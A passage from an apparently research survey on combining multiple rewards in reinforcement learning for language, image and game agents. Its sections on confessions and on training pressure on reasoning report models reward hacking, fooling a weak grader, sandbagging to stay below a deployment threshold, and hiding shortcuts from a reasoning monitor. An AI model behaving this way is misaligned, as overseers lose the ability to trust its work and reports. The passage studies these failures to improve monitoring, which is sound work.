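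Half of each advantage stays evenly spread, and the other half follows relevance. A token three times as relevant as average thus gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. The weights average 1 over the answer. Zhai and colleagues report these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3B | 65.37 | 67.32 | 68.60 |
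| Database queries, 7B | 70.93 | 71.55 | 73.15 |
| Following instructions, Qwen3 4B | 61.12 | 61.37 | 62.54 |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | 56.54 | 56.67 | 57.36 |
| Tool calling, live set, 1.5B | 64.80 | 67.05 | 68.66 |
| Tool calling, live set, 3B | 69.31 | 68.86 | 69.58 |

MRTPO also learned faster. After ten steps of tool-calling training, the 1.5B model produced the right format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the token weights within each answer, accuracy on database queries fell from 73.15% to 71.03%, below GDPO's. This is good evidence that the gain came from where the credit was placed. The extra reading makes each training step 10% to 20% longer, and the method can't help with a reward such as length, which no particular token determines.

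The instruction-following results in the same table are another reason to doubt that GDPO reliably beats GRPO. Each prompt in that task has 5 to 13 separate rewards, so a method for combining many rewards should help most there. But GDPO's lead was at most 0.25 points, less than the variation between training runs.

Researchers also disagree about which reward needs more weight. Zhu and colleagues found that the format reward can reach its maximum early and can then outweigh accuracy. In tool calling, *SAW* (2026) found instead that correctness levelled off early while format kept changing. SAW therefore adjusts the weights during training. When Zhai and colleagues added SAW to GDPO on database queries, accuracy fell from 67.32% to 65.92% for the smaller model and rose from 71.55% to 72.24% for the larger one.

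Their paper lists five more methods from 2026 that modify GDPO, some in conflicting ways. DVAO, for example, multiplies each normalised reward by the original reward's spread within the group, which cancels GDPO's division by that spread. DARA gives extra weight to rewards that vary in only a few groups.

### Gates and vetoes for image models

In image generation, a reward that suits one prompt may be wrong for another. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image model on human preferences and on faithfulness to the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both.

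In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added a third reward for leaving out things the user did not ask for. They used a gate, which turns this reward on only for prompts that a language model has labelled as strict. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome some added flowers, but someone who asks for a minimalist image probably won't.

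They also audited the trained model and found it had learned to exploit the preference reward by adding garbled text and making storybook illustrations look like photographs. They built detectors for these faults and used them as vetoes. If a detector finds a fault, a positive preference score becomes zero and a negative one stays the same. An image without the fault gets no extra reward, so the model gains nothing by learning to satisfy the detector.

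To test each choice, Ban and colleagues had another AI model compare images from the trained FLUX.2-dev with images from the original. A win rate of 0.5 means neither set is better.

| Rewards | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 |
| The same, with the third reward on every prompt | 0.605 |
| The same, with the third reward behind a gate | 0.642 |
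| With the gate and vetoes | 0.635 |
| With the gate, and the detectors as an added reward | 0.526 |

The detectors did far more harm as an added reward than as vetoes. But adding vetoes to the gated rewards did not raise the win rate, and each figure comes from a single training run. The best result, 0.660, came from averaging the parameters of the models trained with and without vetoes. That averaged model scored 69 points higher than the original in blind votes by people on a public leaderboard.

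A gate is compatible with an ordinary scalar reward because it depends only on the prompt, which is part of the state. A veto is also compatible if it acts on a raw score with a fixed cut-off. Here the veto acts on a normalised score, so whether an image loses reward also depends on the other images in the batch.

### What the updates maximise

Training is scalar throughout in the sense that each update uses one number for each answer, or for each token in MRTPO. But in GDPO, the effective weight on reward k is wₖ/σₖ, where wₖ is the weight the developer chose and σₖ is the reward's spread in the current group. A chosen weight of 1 becomes 2 if half of the answers meet a goal, and about 4.1 if 15 of 16 do. As with the standing-up robot's four critics, the effective weights change during training, but in GDPO they also differ from prompt to prompt. Some developers also change the chosen weights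 deliberately. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which trains a model to suggest edits to a picture, normalises five rewards separately and adjusts the weights of two during training. Safe RLHF changes the weight on harm to enforce a limit, while GDPO's division changes the weights even when no limit is set.

No fixed reward for each answer stands behind such updates. It would be natural to conclude that having several rewards makes the difference, but GRPO does something similar with only one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The spread is then √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Without the division, training climbs the success rate p. With it, as Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, training climbs

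2 arcsin √p

which rises most steeply near 0 and 1. Going from 0 to 10% correct adds 0.64 to this quantity, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20. For a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of learning devoted to the very easiest and hardest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

This is a fixed objective, but no fixed reward for answers ranks models the same way. Suppose one model solves problem A half of the time and problem B never, and another does the reverse. Each has a total arcsine score of 1.57 over the two problems. A third model behaves like one of these two at random, so it solves each problem a quarter of the time and scores 2.09. Any fixed reward would give it the average of the other two, as with the robot that tossed a coin to choose a hospital floor, and so could not rank it above both.

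Researchers disagree about whether the division changes the goal. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes GRPO as maximising a rescaled success rate, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also treats the division as part of the objective. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as a way of adjusting the size of each learning step. For a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, the two readings are equivalent, because the rescaled rate, an arcsine, always rises with the success rate p. They differ when one model has to learn many prompts and can't master all of them, because the division then affects which prompts the model improves on.

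When a single reward can take more than two values, even the order of priorities within a prompt can change. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that when GRPO samples two answers, their advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose answers can score 0, 1 or 2. An answer's average advantage is then the chance that a second answer scores lower, minus the chance that it scores higher. If the model scores 0 on 80% of its answers and 1 and 2 on 10% each, raising an answer from 0 to 1 adds 0.9 to its average advantage, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.2. Once the model scores 2 on 80% of its answers and 0 and 1 on 10% each, going from 0 to 1 adds only 0.2, and going from 1 to 2 adds 0.9.

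So the moving weights come from the learning rule, not the number of rewards. They aren't evidence against the expressibility claim, because a developer can still state the goal as a fixed score for each answer. They matter more for the design claim. GDPO's results somewhat support keeping rewards separate until after normalisation, but CorrGRPO, which adds them up first, did better in the only direct comparison. MRTPO provides a stronger reason to keep rewards separate, because a single total doesn't show which tokens each part of it came from.

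### The rewards of a current model

NVIDIA's Nemotron models show how developers combine rewards. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a single training run that covers many kinds of task. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports training a later model on human preferences, then in several stages on tasks that require tools. Further training on one type of tool use kept raising the average share of requirements the model met, but not the official test score, which counts only tasks that pass a threshold.

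*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives exact rewards for additional training of another open-weight model in the family. In the tool-use run, the model earns the share c of required criteria that it meets, minus a term for including prohibited content. If it causes a side effect that nobody requested, its reward is instead

0.25c − 0.25

so even an agent that meets every criterion earns 0. An attempt to reach the software behind the test environment earns −0.25 whatever else the agent achieves. These rules resemble a veto more than a weighted sum, because success on the task can't outweigh a serious violation. They still produce one number.

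In a separate run, which trains the model to obey constraints, an answer loses up to 0.25 in reward if it runs past 32,768 tokens and its reward is no higher than its group's average. The reward for the same long answer to the same prompt can therefore change with the model's other answers in the group, even before any normalisation. Comparing the answer's reward with a fixed cut-off instead would remove this dependence, so the dependence is probably a convenience of training and not part of what the developers want from the model.

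## Language models with separate rewards for separate outputs or skills

In the previous section, developers used every reward to improve the same answer. A developer can instead use a separate reward for each output, such as an answer and a report about that answer, or for each skill, such as mathematics and coding. The developer then doesn't have to add the rewards together, although this may still be possible.

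### A report rewarded only for honesty

A model can learn to earn a high score without doing what the user asked, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reveal such shortcuts. After answering, the model is told to produce a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.

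During training, the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score affects only the confession. A model that admits to cheating therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line that rewards people for turning themselves in.

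To see why the scores must stay separate, suppose a cheating answer has earned 1. An honest admission earns another 1, while a denial earns 0.5 on average because it fools the confession's grader half the time. With separate scores, the model gets 2 in total for admitting and 1.5 for denying. If an admission also cancelled the answer's reward, the total for admitting would fall to 1, so the model would learn to deny.

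Letting the confession's score count towards the answer would cause a different problem, because the model would learn to cheat when cheating is easy to confess. Suppose a careful attempt at a hard task scores 0.6 on average and the confession about it scores 0.7, because the model can't be sure that it followed every instruction. A blatant shortcut scores only 0.5, but the confession about it scores 0.95, because the fault is easy to describe. The shortcut then has the higher total, 1.45 to 1.3, even though the careful attempt is the better answer by its own score.

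The confession's grader can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to score well. On a hard programming problem, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance with a trick, so training favours the trick. But when the model confesses, it can point to the trick it used, and the grader can easily check that admission. Even if a denial would fool the grader half the time, admitting the trick scores better as long as the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time.

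This argument depends on what the grader can check. If the grader can't find a fault in the answer without being told about it, checking a confession that reports no fault is as hard as checking the answer, and that confession may score as well as an honest one.

OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. The share of misconduct that went unreported must therefore be higher. If the model misbehaved half the time, for example, that share would be 8.8%. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to confusion, such as unclear instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed.

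Another experiment tested the argument about honesty directly. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and a weak grader that counted badly scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the grader caught fewer and fewer violations in the answers. The model's confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. This is good evidence for the argument, but only for a fault that is easy to check once pointed out.

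Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to report only that it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. The model often admitted that it had given wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment.

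Confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it. OpenAI also used relatively little computing power and data in these experiments. A confession may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while the reasoning a model writes before its answer might reveal it. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

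### Training pressure on the reasoning

Written reasoning is useful for monitoring partly because developers try not to reward or punish what it contains. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did put this kind of pressure on the reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

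During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

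Penalising a model when a grader notices a shortcut in its reasoning could produce this pattern, because the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Suppose a shortcut earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, and the penalty for writing about a shortcut is 0.5. A shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model writes about it and 1 if it doesn't, so training favours taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

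Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden during grading. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. The quoted passage gives no rate of shortcuts for the second run, so it doesn't establish that the pressure also caused the 26% rise.

Developers can choose separately what a grader reads and what its score trains. The confession's grader has to judge claims about the answer, but its score trains only the confession. In Google's run, the training acted on the reasoning, which made the reasoning less reliable as evidence of shortcuts. This does not count against the expressibility claim, because the reward expressed the wrong goal, much as Roach's reward did when it taught cars to wait at green lights.

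### Rewriting two rewards as one

Simply adding the two scores would change what a model with confessions learns, but a different single reward for the whole output has the same best policy. Let R₁(a) be the score for answer a, and R₂(a, c) the score for confession c after that answer. Let V(a) be the highest average score that any way of confessing can earn after answer a. The reward is

R₁(a) + R₂(a, c) − V(a)

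If the model confesses in the best way, the last two terms cancel on average, so answers are ranked only by R₁. R₂ still determines how the possible confessions for any given answer rank. In the earlier example, the careful attempt now totals 0.6 and the shortcut 0.5, so the careful attempt again scores higher.

Nobody knows V(a) before training. A developer could sample several confessions for each answer and subtract their average score instead. That would remove the confession's influence on the answer, but the average changes as the model learns, so the reward would no longer be fixed.

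The axioms of Bowling and colleagues allow another approach, in which the discount factor is 0 at a chosen step. If that step is the end of the answer, nothing in the confession affects the answer's return. But the return counted from the prompt then leaves out the confession, so the developer has to treat the confession as a second task that starts from a finished answer. Each task then has an ordinary scalar reward, as each demon does in Horde.

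If one model answers better and another confesses more honestly, the two rewards do not determine which model is better. A developer choosing between them has to decide how much weight to give honesty relative to answer quality. A weighted sum of the two average scores can express that decision, so confessions are not a counterexample to the expressibility claim.

A single total would still make learning harder. Suppose the model produces two samples. In one, a good answer scores 1 and a dishonest confession scores 0. In the other, a bad answer scores 0 and an honest confession scores 1. Both totals are 1, so GRPO, which compares totals, would get no learning signal from this pair. Separate scores would reinforce both the good answer and the honest confession. Adding the answer's score to the confession's reward also only adds noise, because the answer is finished before the confession starts.

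Scoring answers and confessions separately doesn't fully isolate them. The same network produces both, so training on confessions can still change the answers through shared parameters.

### Mixing policies

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a method that keeps the rewards separate for longer. PRISM trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on at least one reward. All the policies use the same language model, but each has its own prefix, a short learned input that changes how the model behaves.

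To write an answer, PRISM runs all the policies side by side. For each possible next token, every policy computes a score called a logit, which determines how likely it is to choose that token. PRISM combines the logits as

z = α₁z₁ + … + α_N z_N − βz⁻

where z₁ to z_N come from the policies for the N rewards, z⁻ comes from the negative policy, and the α's minus β equal 1. Suppose there are two rewards, for correctness and format, each with a weight of 0.55, and β is 0.1. The correctness policy gives two tokens logits of 2 and 1, the format policy gives them 0 and 1, and the negative policy gives them 1 and −1. The combined logits are 1.0 and 1.2, so PRISM slightly favours the second token, although the correctness policy alone would favour the first.

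During training, the combined policy generates the answers, and each reward then updates its own policy and the shared network. The exception is the negative policy, which updates only its own prefix so that the shared network doesn't learn to fail.

Despite the paper's title, Liang and colleagues derive the method from a mixture of rewards. They start with a weighted sum of the rewards, subtract a penalty that is large whenever any reward is low, and add the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. If μ is the reference policy, ψ the penalty for low rewards and η a constant, the best policy is proportional to

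μ · exp(η(α₁R₁ + … + α_N R_N − βψ))

Because the weights add up to 1, this equals the product of the best policies for each reward alone, each raised to the power of its weight, divided by the negative policy raised to the power β. Taking logarithms turns the product into the weighted sum of logits. So, in theory, mixing the policies gives the same result as mixing the rewards, and PRISM is not a counterexample to the expressibility claim. The equality is exact for whole answers, but PRISM mixes one token at a time, which is only an approximation because it ignores how well the policies will agree on later tokens.

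The difference is in how well the model learns. The table shows the percentage of science questions that each model answered both correctly and in the required format.

| Model and test | GRPO on summed rewards | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, ScienceQA | 54.02 | 58.04 | 68.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, GPQA | 6.25 | 8.71 | 28.35 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ScienceQA | 76.26 | 76.26 | 76.45 |
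| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GPQA | 21.21 | 21.43 | 25.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ScienceQA | 83.55 | 82.80 | 84.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GPQA | 27.46 | 26.79 | 28.57 |

The gains are large only for the DeepSeek model, and on GPQA they come mostly from using the right format more often. That model used the right format in 81% of its answers with PRISM and 26% with GDPO, while its accuracy was 33% with PRISM and 28% with GDPO. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the paper reports an overall lead of 8.04 points over the best alternative, but this includes an average that doesn't match its components. Correcting the average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

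PRISM scored 53.46% accuracy on a tool-calling test, compared with 52.13% for GDPO. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a shared one, accuracy fell to 52.56%, so the separation seems to account for much of PRISM's small lead.

PRISM also lets a user change the trade-off between rewards after training. With three rewards, for correctness, format and length, raising each reward's weight in turn from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the best result on the corresponding measure. But the model has to compute each token four times, once for each reward and once for the negative policy.

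### Specialists combined by distillation

Developers can also train a separate model for each skill and then teach one model to imitate them all. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a model with 309 billion parameters:

1. Train a general model on examples of good answers.
2. Use reinforcement learning to turn it into several specialists, each with its own rewards, for skills such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety.
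3. Have a student model answer prompts from every area, and have the specialist for each prompt's area give feedback on every token.

The last stage is on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own answers. The advantage of each token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. By default, the developers also add a multiple of an ordinary advantage based on the answer's final score.

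| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The technical report claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all areas, but the last two rows contradict this. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, and the student got worse.

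DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The model's developers compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, not only for the one the student chose.

A single model can train on all the areas jointly and still keep their rewards separate. A mathematics prompt gets only the mathematics reward, and a coding prompt gets only the coding reward. Because the prompt is part of the state, these rewards together form one ordinary Markov reward. The share of prompts from each area acts as that area's weight. Each answer gets only one area's reward, so the rewards can conflict only through their updates to the shared parameters.

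Distillation mainly changes how the model receives credit. In reinforcement learning on final scores, every token in an answer usually gets the same advantage, but a teacher model scores each token separately. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that uses the ratio of the specialist's probability for each token to that of the model it started from, rather than to the student's. If the specialist had reached the best possible policy for its reward and drift penalty, the logarithm of this ratio would be proportional to the token's advantage under the specialist's objective. A teacher trained on a single final score can therefore provide feedback on every token.

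### Joint training compared with distillation

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. They also tried merging weights, which means adding a fraction of each specialist's parameter changes to the original model. For each test, the specialists' column in the table shows the score of the specialist for that area.

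| Test and model | Specialists | Joint training | Distillation | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests, Qwen3 4B | 63.9 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Average of eight tests, Qwen3 8B | 53.8 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| AIME 2026, Qwen3 8B | 39.9 | 47.2 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| IFBench (instruction following), Qwen3 4B | 49.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 | 41.0 |

The averages are close, but the methods suit different skills. Training in mathematics, science or coding also helps with the other two, so a model trained on them jointly can beat the mathematics specialist. Instruction following gains little from the other areas and made up only 19% of the joint training prompts, so joint training fell well behind on that skill. Distillation stayed close to the specialists in every area but did not beat them on average. The version that Wu and colleagues tested includes no final score, so it trains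 the student only to match its teachers.

Joint training used about 0.6 times as much compute as training the five specialists. Distillation added less than 0.2 times that amount, but it needs the specialists first, so it used the most compute overall. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a similar ratio, with 10,051 GPU hours for joint training and 17,230 for specialists and distillation. The average scores over nine tests were about 61.2 and 61.6, respectively.

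These results give the design claim some support, since one reward that depends on the prompt does about as well as separate specialists and takes fewer resources. But the right mix of prompts can be hard to find. The developers of the medical model KMed-31B used distillation because they found it difficult to balance the areas in joint training. *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out that distillation can also be unbalanced, because some areas have longer answers or larger gaps between teacher and student than others.

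A weak teacher can also hold the student back. In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher for simulated kitchen tasks succeeded 42.8% of the time. The distilled student reached 44.8%, but joint training on task success reached 46.4%.

The two kinds of feedback can work together. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trains a student on the final scores for four types of reasoning puzzle, and strengthens the part of each update that points in the direction the specialist had changed. This student averaged 58.77, compared with 47.68 for joint training and 44.65 for the specialists, and beat the specialist for each of the four types. Plain distillation improved quickly at first but levelled off near the specialists' average.

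## Several agents learning together

Unlike the specialists in the previous section, agents that learn at the same time in a shared environment each receive a reward that also depends on what the others are learning. The agents may all receive the same reward, or each may have its own.

### One reward for a team

In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one soldier and saw only what was within its soldier's sight range. The whole team received one reward, equal to the damage it did to the enemy plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for killing every enemy.

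A single controller that saw the whole battle and moved every soldier would face an ordinary task with this reward. But if eight soldiers have ten possible actions each, the controller must choose among 100 million combinations at every step. Alternatively, each agent can run Q-learning on its own. This is simple but unstable, because each agent's estimates go out of date as the other agents change their behaviour.

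An older method, value decomposition networks (VDN), estimates the team's value as the sum of one number per agent. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest number, and together these choices give the highest sum. QMIX keeps this property under a weaker condition. The team's value Q_tot can be any function of the agents' numbers Qₐ that never falls when one of them rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0

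A mixing network computes this function. Its weights can't be negative, and other networks set them using the full state of the battle, which is available during training. After training, the team doesn't need the mixing network, because each agent only has to compare its own numbers.

Rashid and colleagues show the difference with a game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which pays the team 7 whatever happens next, and a risky one. In the risky option, each agent then chooses A or B. The team gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The sums that best fit these payoffs are 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5, so a team that relies on sums expects at most 6.5 from the risky option and takes the safe 7, as VDN did. QMIX learned the correct values and earned 8.

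QMIX is also limited because it can't exactly represent values when each agent's best move depends on what the others do at the same moment. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor may be able to pass only if both step to their own left or both step to their own right.

In the StarCraft battles, the agents that learned independently never won consistently. QMIX did best overall, although VDN matched it on a map with eight identical soldiers. On two maps with mixed types of soldier, VDN did worse than a rule of attacking the nearest enemy. The agents fought the game's built-in AI at medium difficulty, so these results are a poor guide to what current methods can do. A later QMIX paper, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built from such battles, to compare QMIX with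 the growing number of alternatives.

The agents in QMIX share a single reward, whereas each of the learners that played Ms. Pac-Man had its own. Each QMIX agent computes values for its own actions, but only the combined value predicts a return. QMIX therefore splits the value estimate and the choice of actions among agents that all pursue the same goal, so it is not a counterexample to the expressibility claim.

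### Rewards that evolve to win a game

In Capture the Flag, two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play a version of it in the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Each agent saw only the screen image from its own point of view and took 4,500 actions per game. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing.

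Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward based on 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent (which sends them back to their base) or losing a flag to the other team. Every agent had its own table of 13 weights, and whenever an event occurred, it received the corresponding weight as its reward. Training thus had two levels:

- Inner level: each agent learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of its internal rewards.
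- Outer level: a slower process adjusts the weights to increase the probability that the agent's team wins.

The outer process worked on a population of 30 agents, which played with and against one another. From time to time, it compared one agent with another and, if the first was too weak, replaced it with a copy of the stronger one, including its table of weights. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%. The process tuned other settings, such as the learning rate, in the same way. The weight on picking up the flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture roughly doubled.

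One test shows how much the evolved rewards helped. Two copies of an agent had to fetch as many flags as possible on an unfamiliar map with no opponents. None of these agents had trained on this task.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Quake's standard points, playing against itself | 9 |
| Quake's standard points, in a population | 14 |
| Evolved rewards, in a population | 23 |
| Evolved rewards, in a population, with a memory that works at two speeds | 37 |

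The increase from 14 to 23 comes from the evolved rewards, because nothing else differed between those two agents. In the full game, the best agents trained on the standard points remained weaker than strong human players, while the complete agents became much stronger.

Forty people who had played similar games also played with and against the complete agents. On maps that were new to everyone, teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Two professional game testers learned to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map after six hours of studying the agents' preferred routes. When the map changed with every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents were faster and aimed better than people, and 80% of their tags succeeded, compared with 48% of people's. When Jaderberg and colleagues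 reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did.

These agents support the view that a single outer objective can produce many inner rewards, much as evolution has given animals hunger and thirst. The outer objective was a single number, the probability of winning, and it led to a different table of 13 weights for each agent. Each inner reward is itself a scalar, so these results don't conflict with the expressibility claim. Silver, a co-author of this paper, later helped to propose the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

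Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent pursuing a single outer reward could develop inner rewards, which could speed up learning by giving feedback sooner. But the agent would have to modify its own internal structure to develop them, and they think it is more practical for people to design agents with several rewards from the start. They also expect that specifying several rewards will usually be easier than specifying one that covers everything of interest.

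Capture the Flag partly supports this objection. People chose the 13 events and decided whether each would start as a reward or a penalty, so the search only had to find the sizes of the rewards and penalties. It also needed a lot of training, about 450,000 games. But the sizes it found worked better than the points Quake's designers had chosen, although those points were meant for a scoreboard and not for training. It may be sensible for people to choose what to measure and use a search to set how much each measurement counts.

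### Language models that set their own problems

The Capture the Flag agents all played the same role. In some recent systems for training language models, one learner sets problems and another solves them, and each role has its own reward.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles. As the proposer, it writes short Python programs with inputs. As the solver, it has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct a program from examples. The system checks answers by running the code, so people don't have to supply any problems or solutions. If p is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, the rewards are

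- proposer: 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1
- solver: 1 for a correct answer

Wrong answers earn −0.5 and badly formatted ones −1. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the proposer the highest rewards for problems that the solver almost never solves, although they write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most. A problem that the solver gets right 10% of the time earns 0.9, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5.

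This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size in the comparison, trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues state the overall objective as a weighted sum of the two rewards, as if the system had a single reward, but the training doesn't follow that sum. It updates the model's proposals using only the proposer's reward and its solutions using only the solver's, so in effect a single network plays both sides of a game. The separate updates avoid a problem with the sum. If the weights are equal and the penalties are left out, the two rewards add up to (1 − p) + p = 1 for any problem that the solver sometimes solves, so the model could get better at solving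 the problem without increasing the sum.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two separate copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, and extended the idea to mathematics problems that no program checks. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. Now let p be the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The Challenger's reward is

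max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − c)

where c is the share of the current batch that consists of similar questions, which discourages repetition. The Challenger therefore does best with varied questions on which half of the Solver's answers agree. The Solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the most common one, so it can earn the full reward for a mistake that it makes consistently.

For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score rose from 42.57 to 49.93 in mathematics and from 26.34 to 31.15 in general reasoning. (The paper's abstract gives gains of 6.49 and 7.54 points, which don't match these scores.) But the improvement did not last. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues compared the two separate models with a single model in both roles:

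| Round | Mathematics score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Mathematics score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The "correct labels" are the questions for which another AI model judged the Solver's most common answer to be right. Their share fell as the questions became harder, and eventually the Solver's score fell too. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct. Separate models did better in the table, but that advantage may hold only when the Solver's own votes decide what is correct. Absolute Zero used one model successfully, with Python checking the answers.

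Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, added a third learner, a Judge, so that the method also works for tasks without a single right answer, such as creative writing. The Judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, which is the Solver's reward. If s is the Solver's average score on a task, the Challenger earns

max(0, 1 − s − c)

for a well-formed task, where c is again a penalty for repetition. A malformed task earns −1 − c.

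The Judge learns without a reward, from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should also be better than one written in a single attempt. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check the pairs, it picked the assembled answer in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, but in roughly 70% to 80% later. So at first, most pairs of this kind trained the Judge to favor the worse answer.

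The system still improved through all ten rounds of training, whereas R-Zero peaked after two. J-Zero's 4-billion-parameter Solver scored 54.38 on tasks with checkable answers and 20.81 on open-ended ones, compared with 49.64 and 12.66 for R-Zero. When the Judge stayed fixed, the Solver scored 52.72 and 16.37, so training the Judge helped more on open-ended tasks. The Judge began as an existing reward model, so the system didn't start entirely from nothing.

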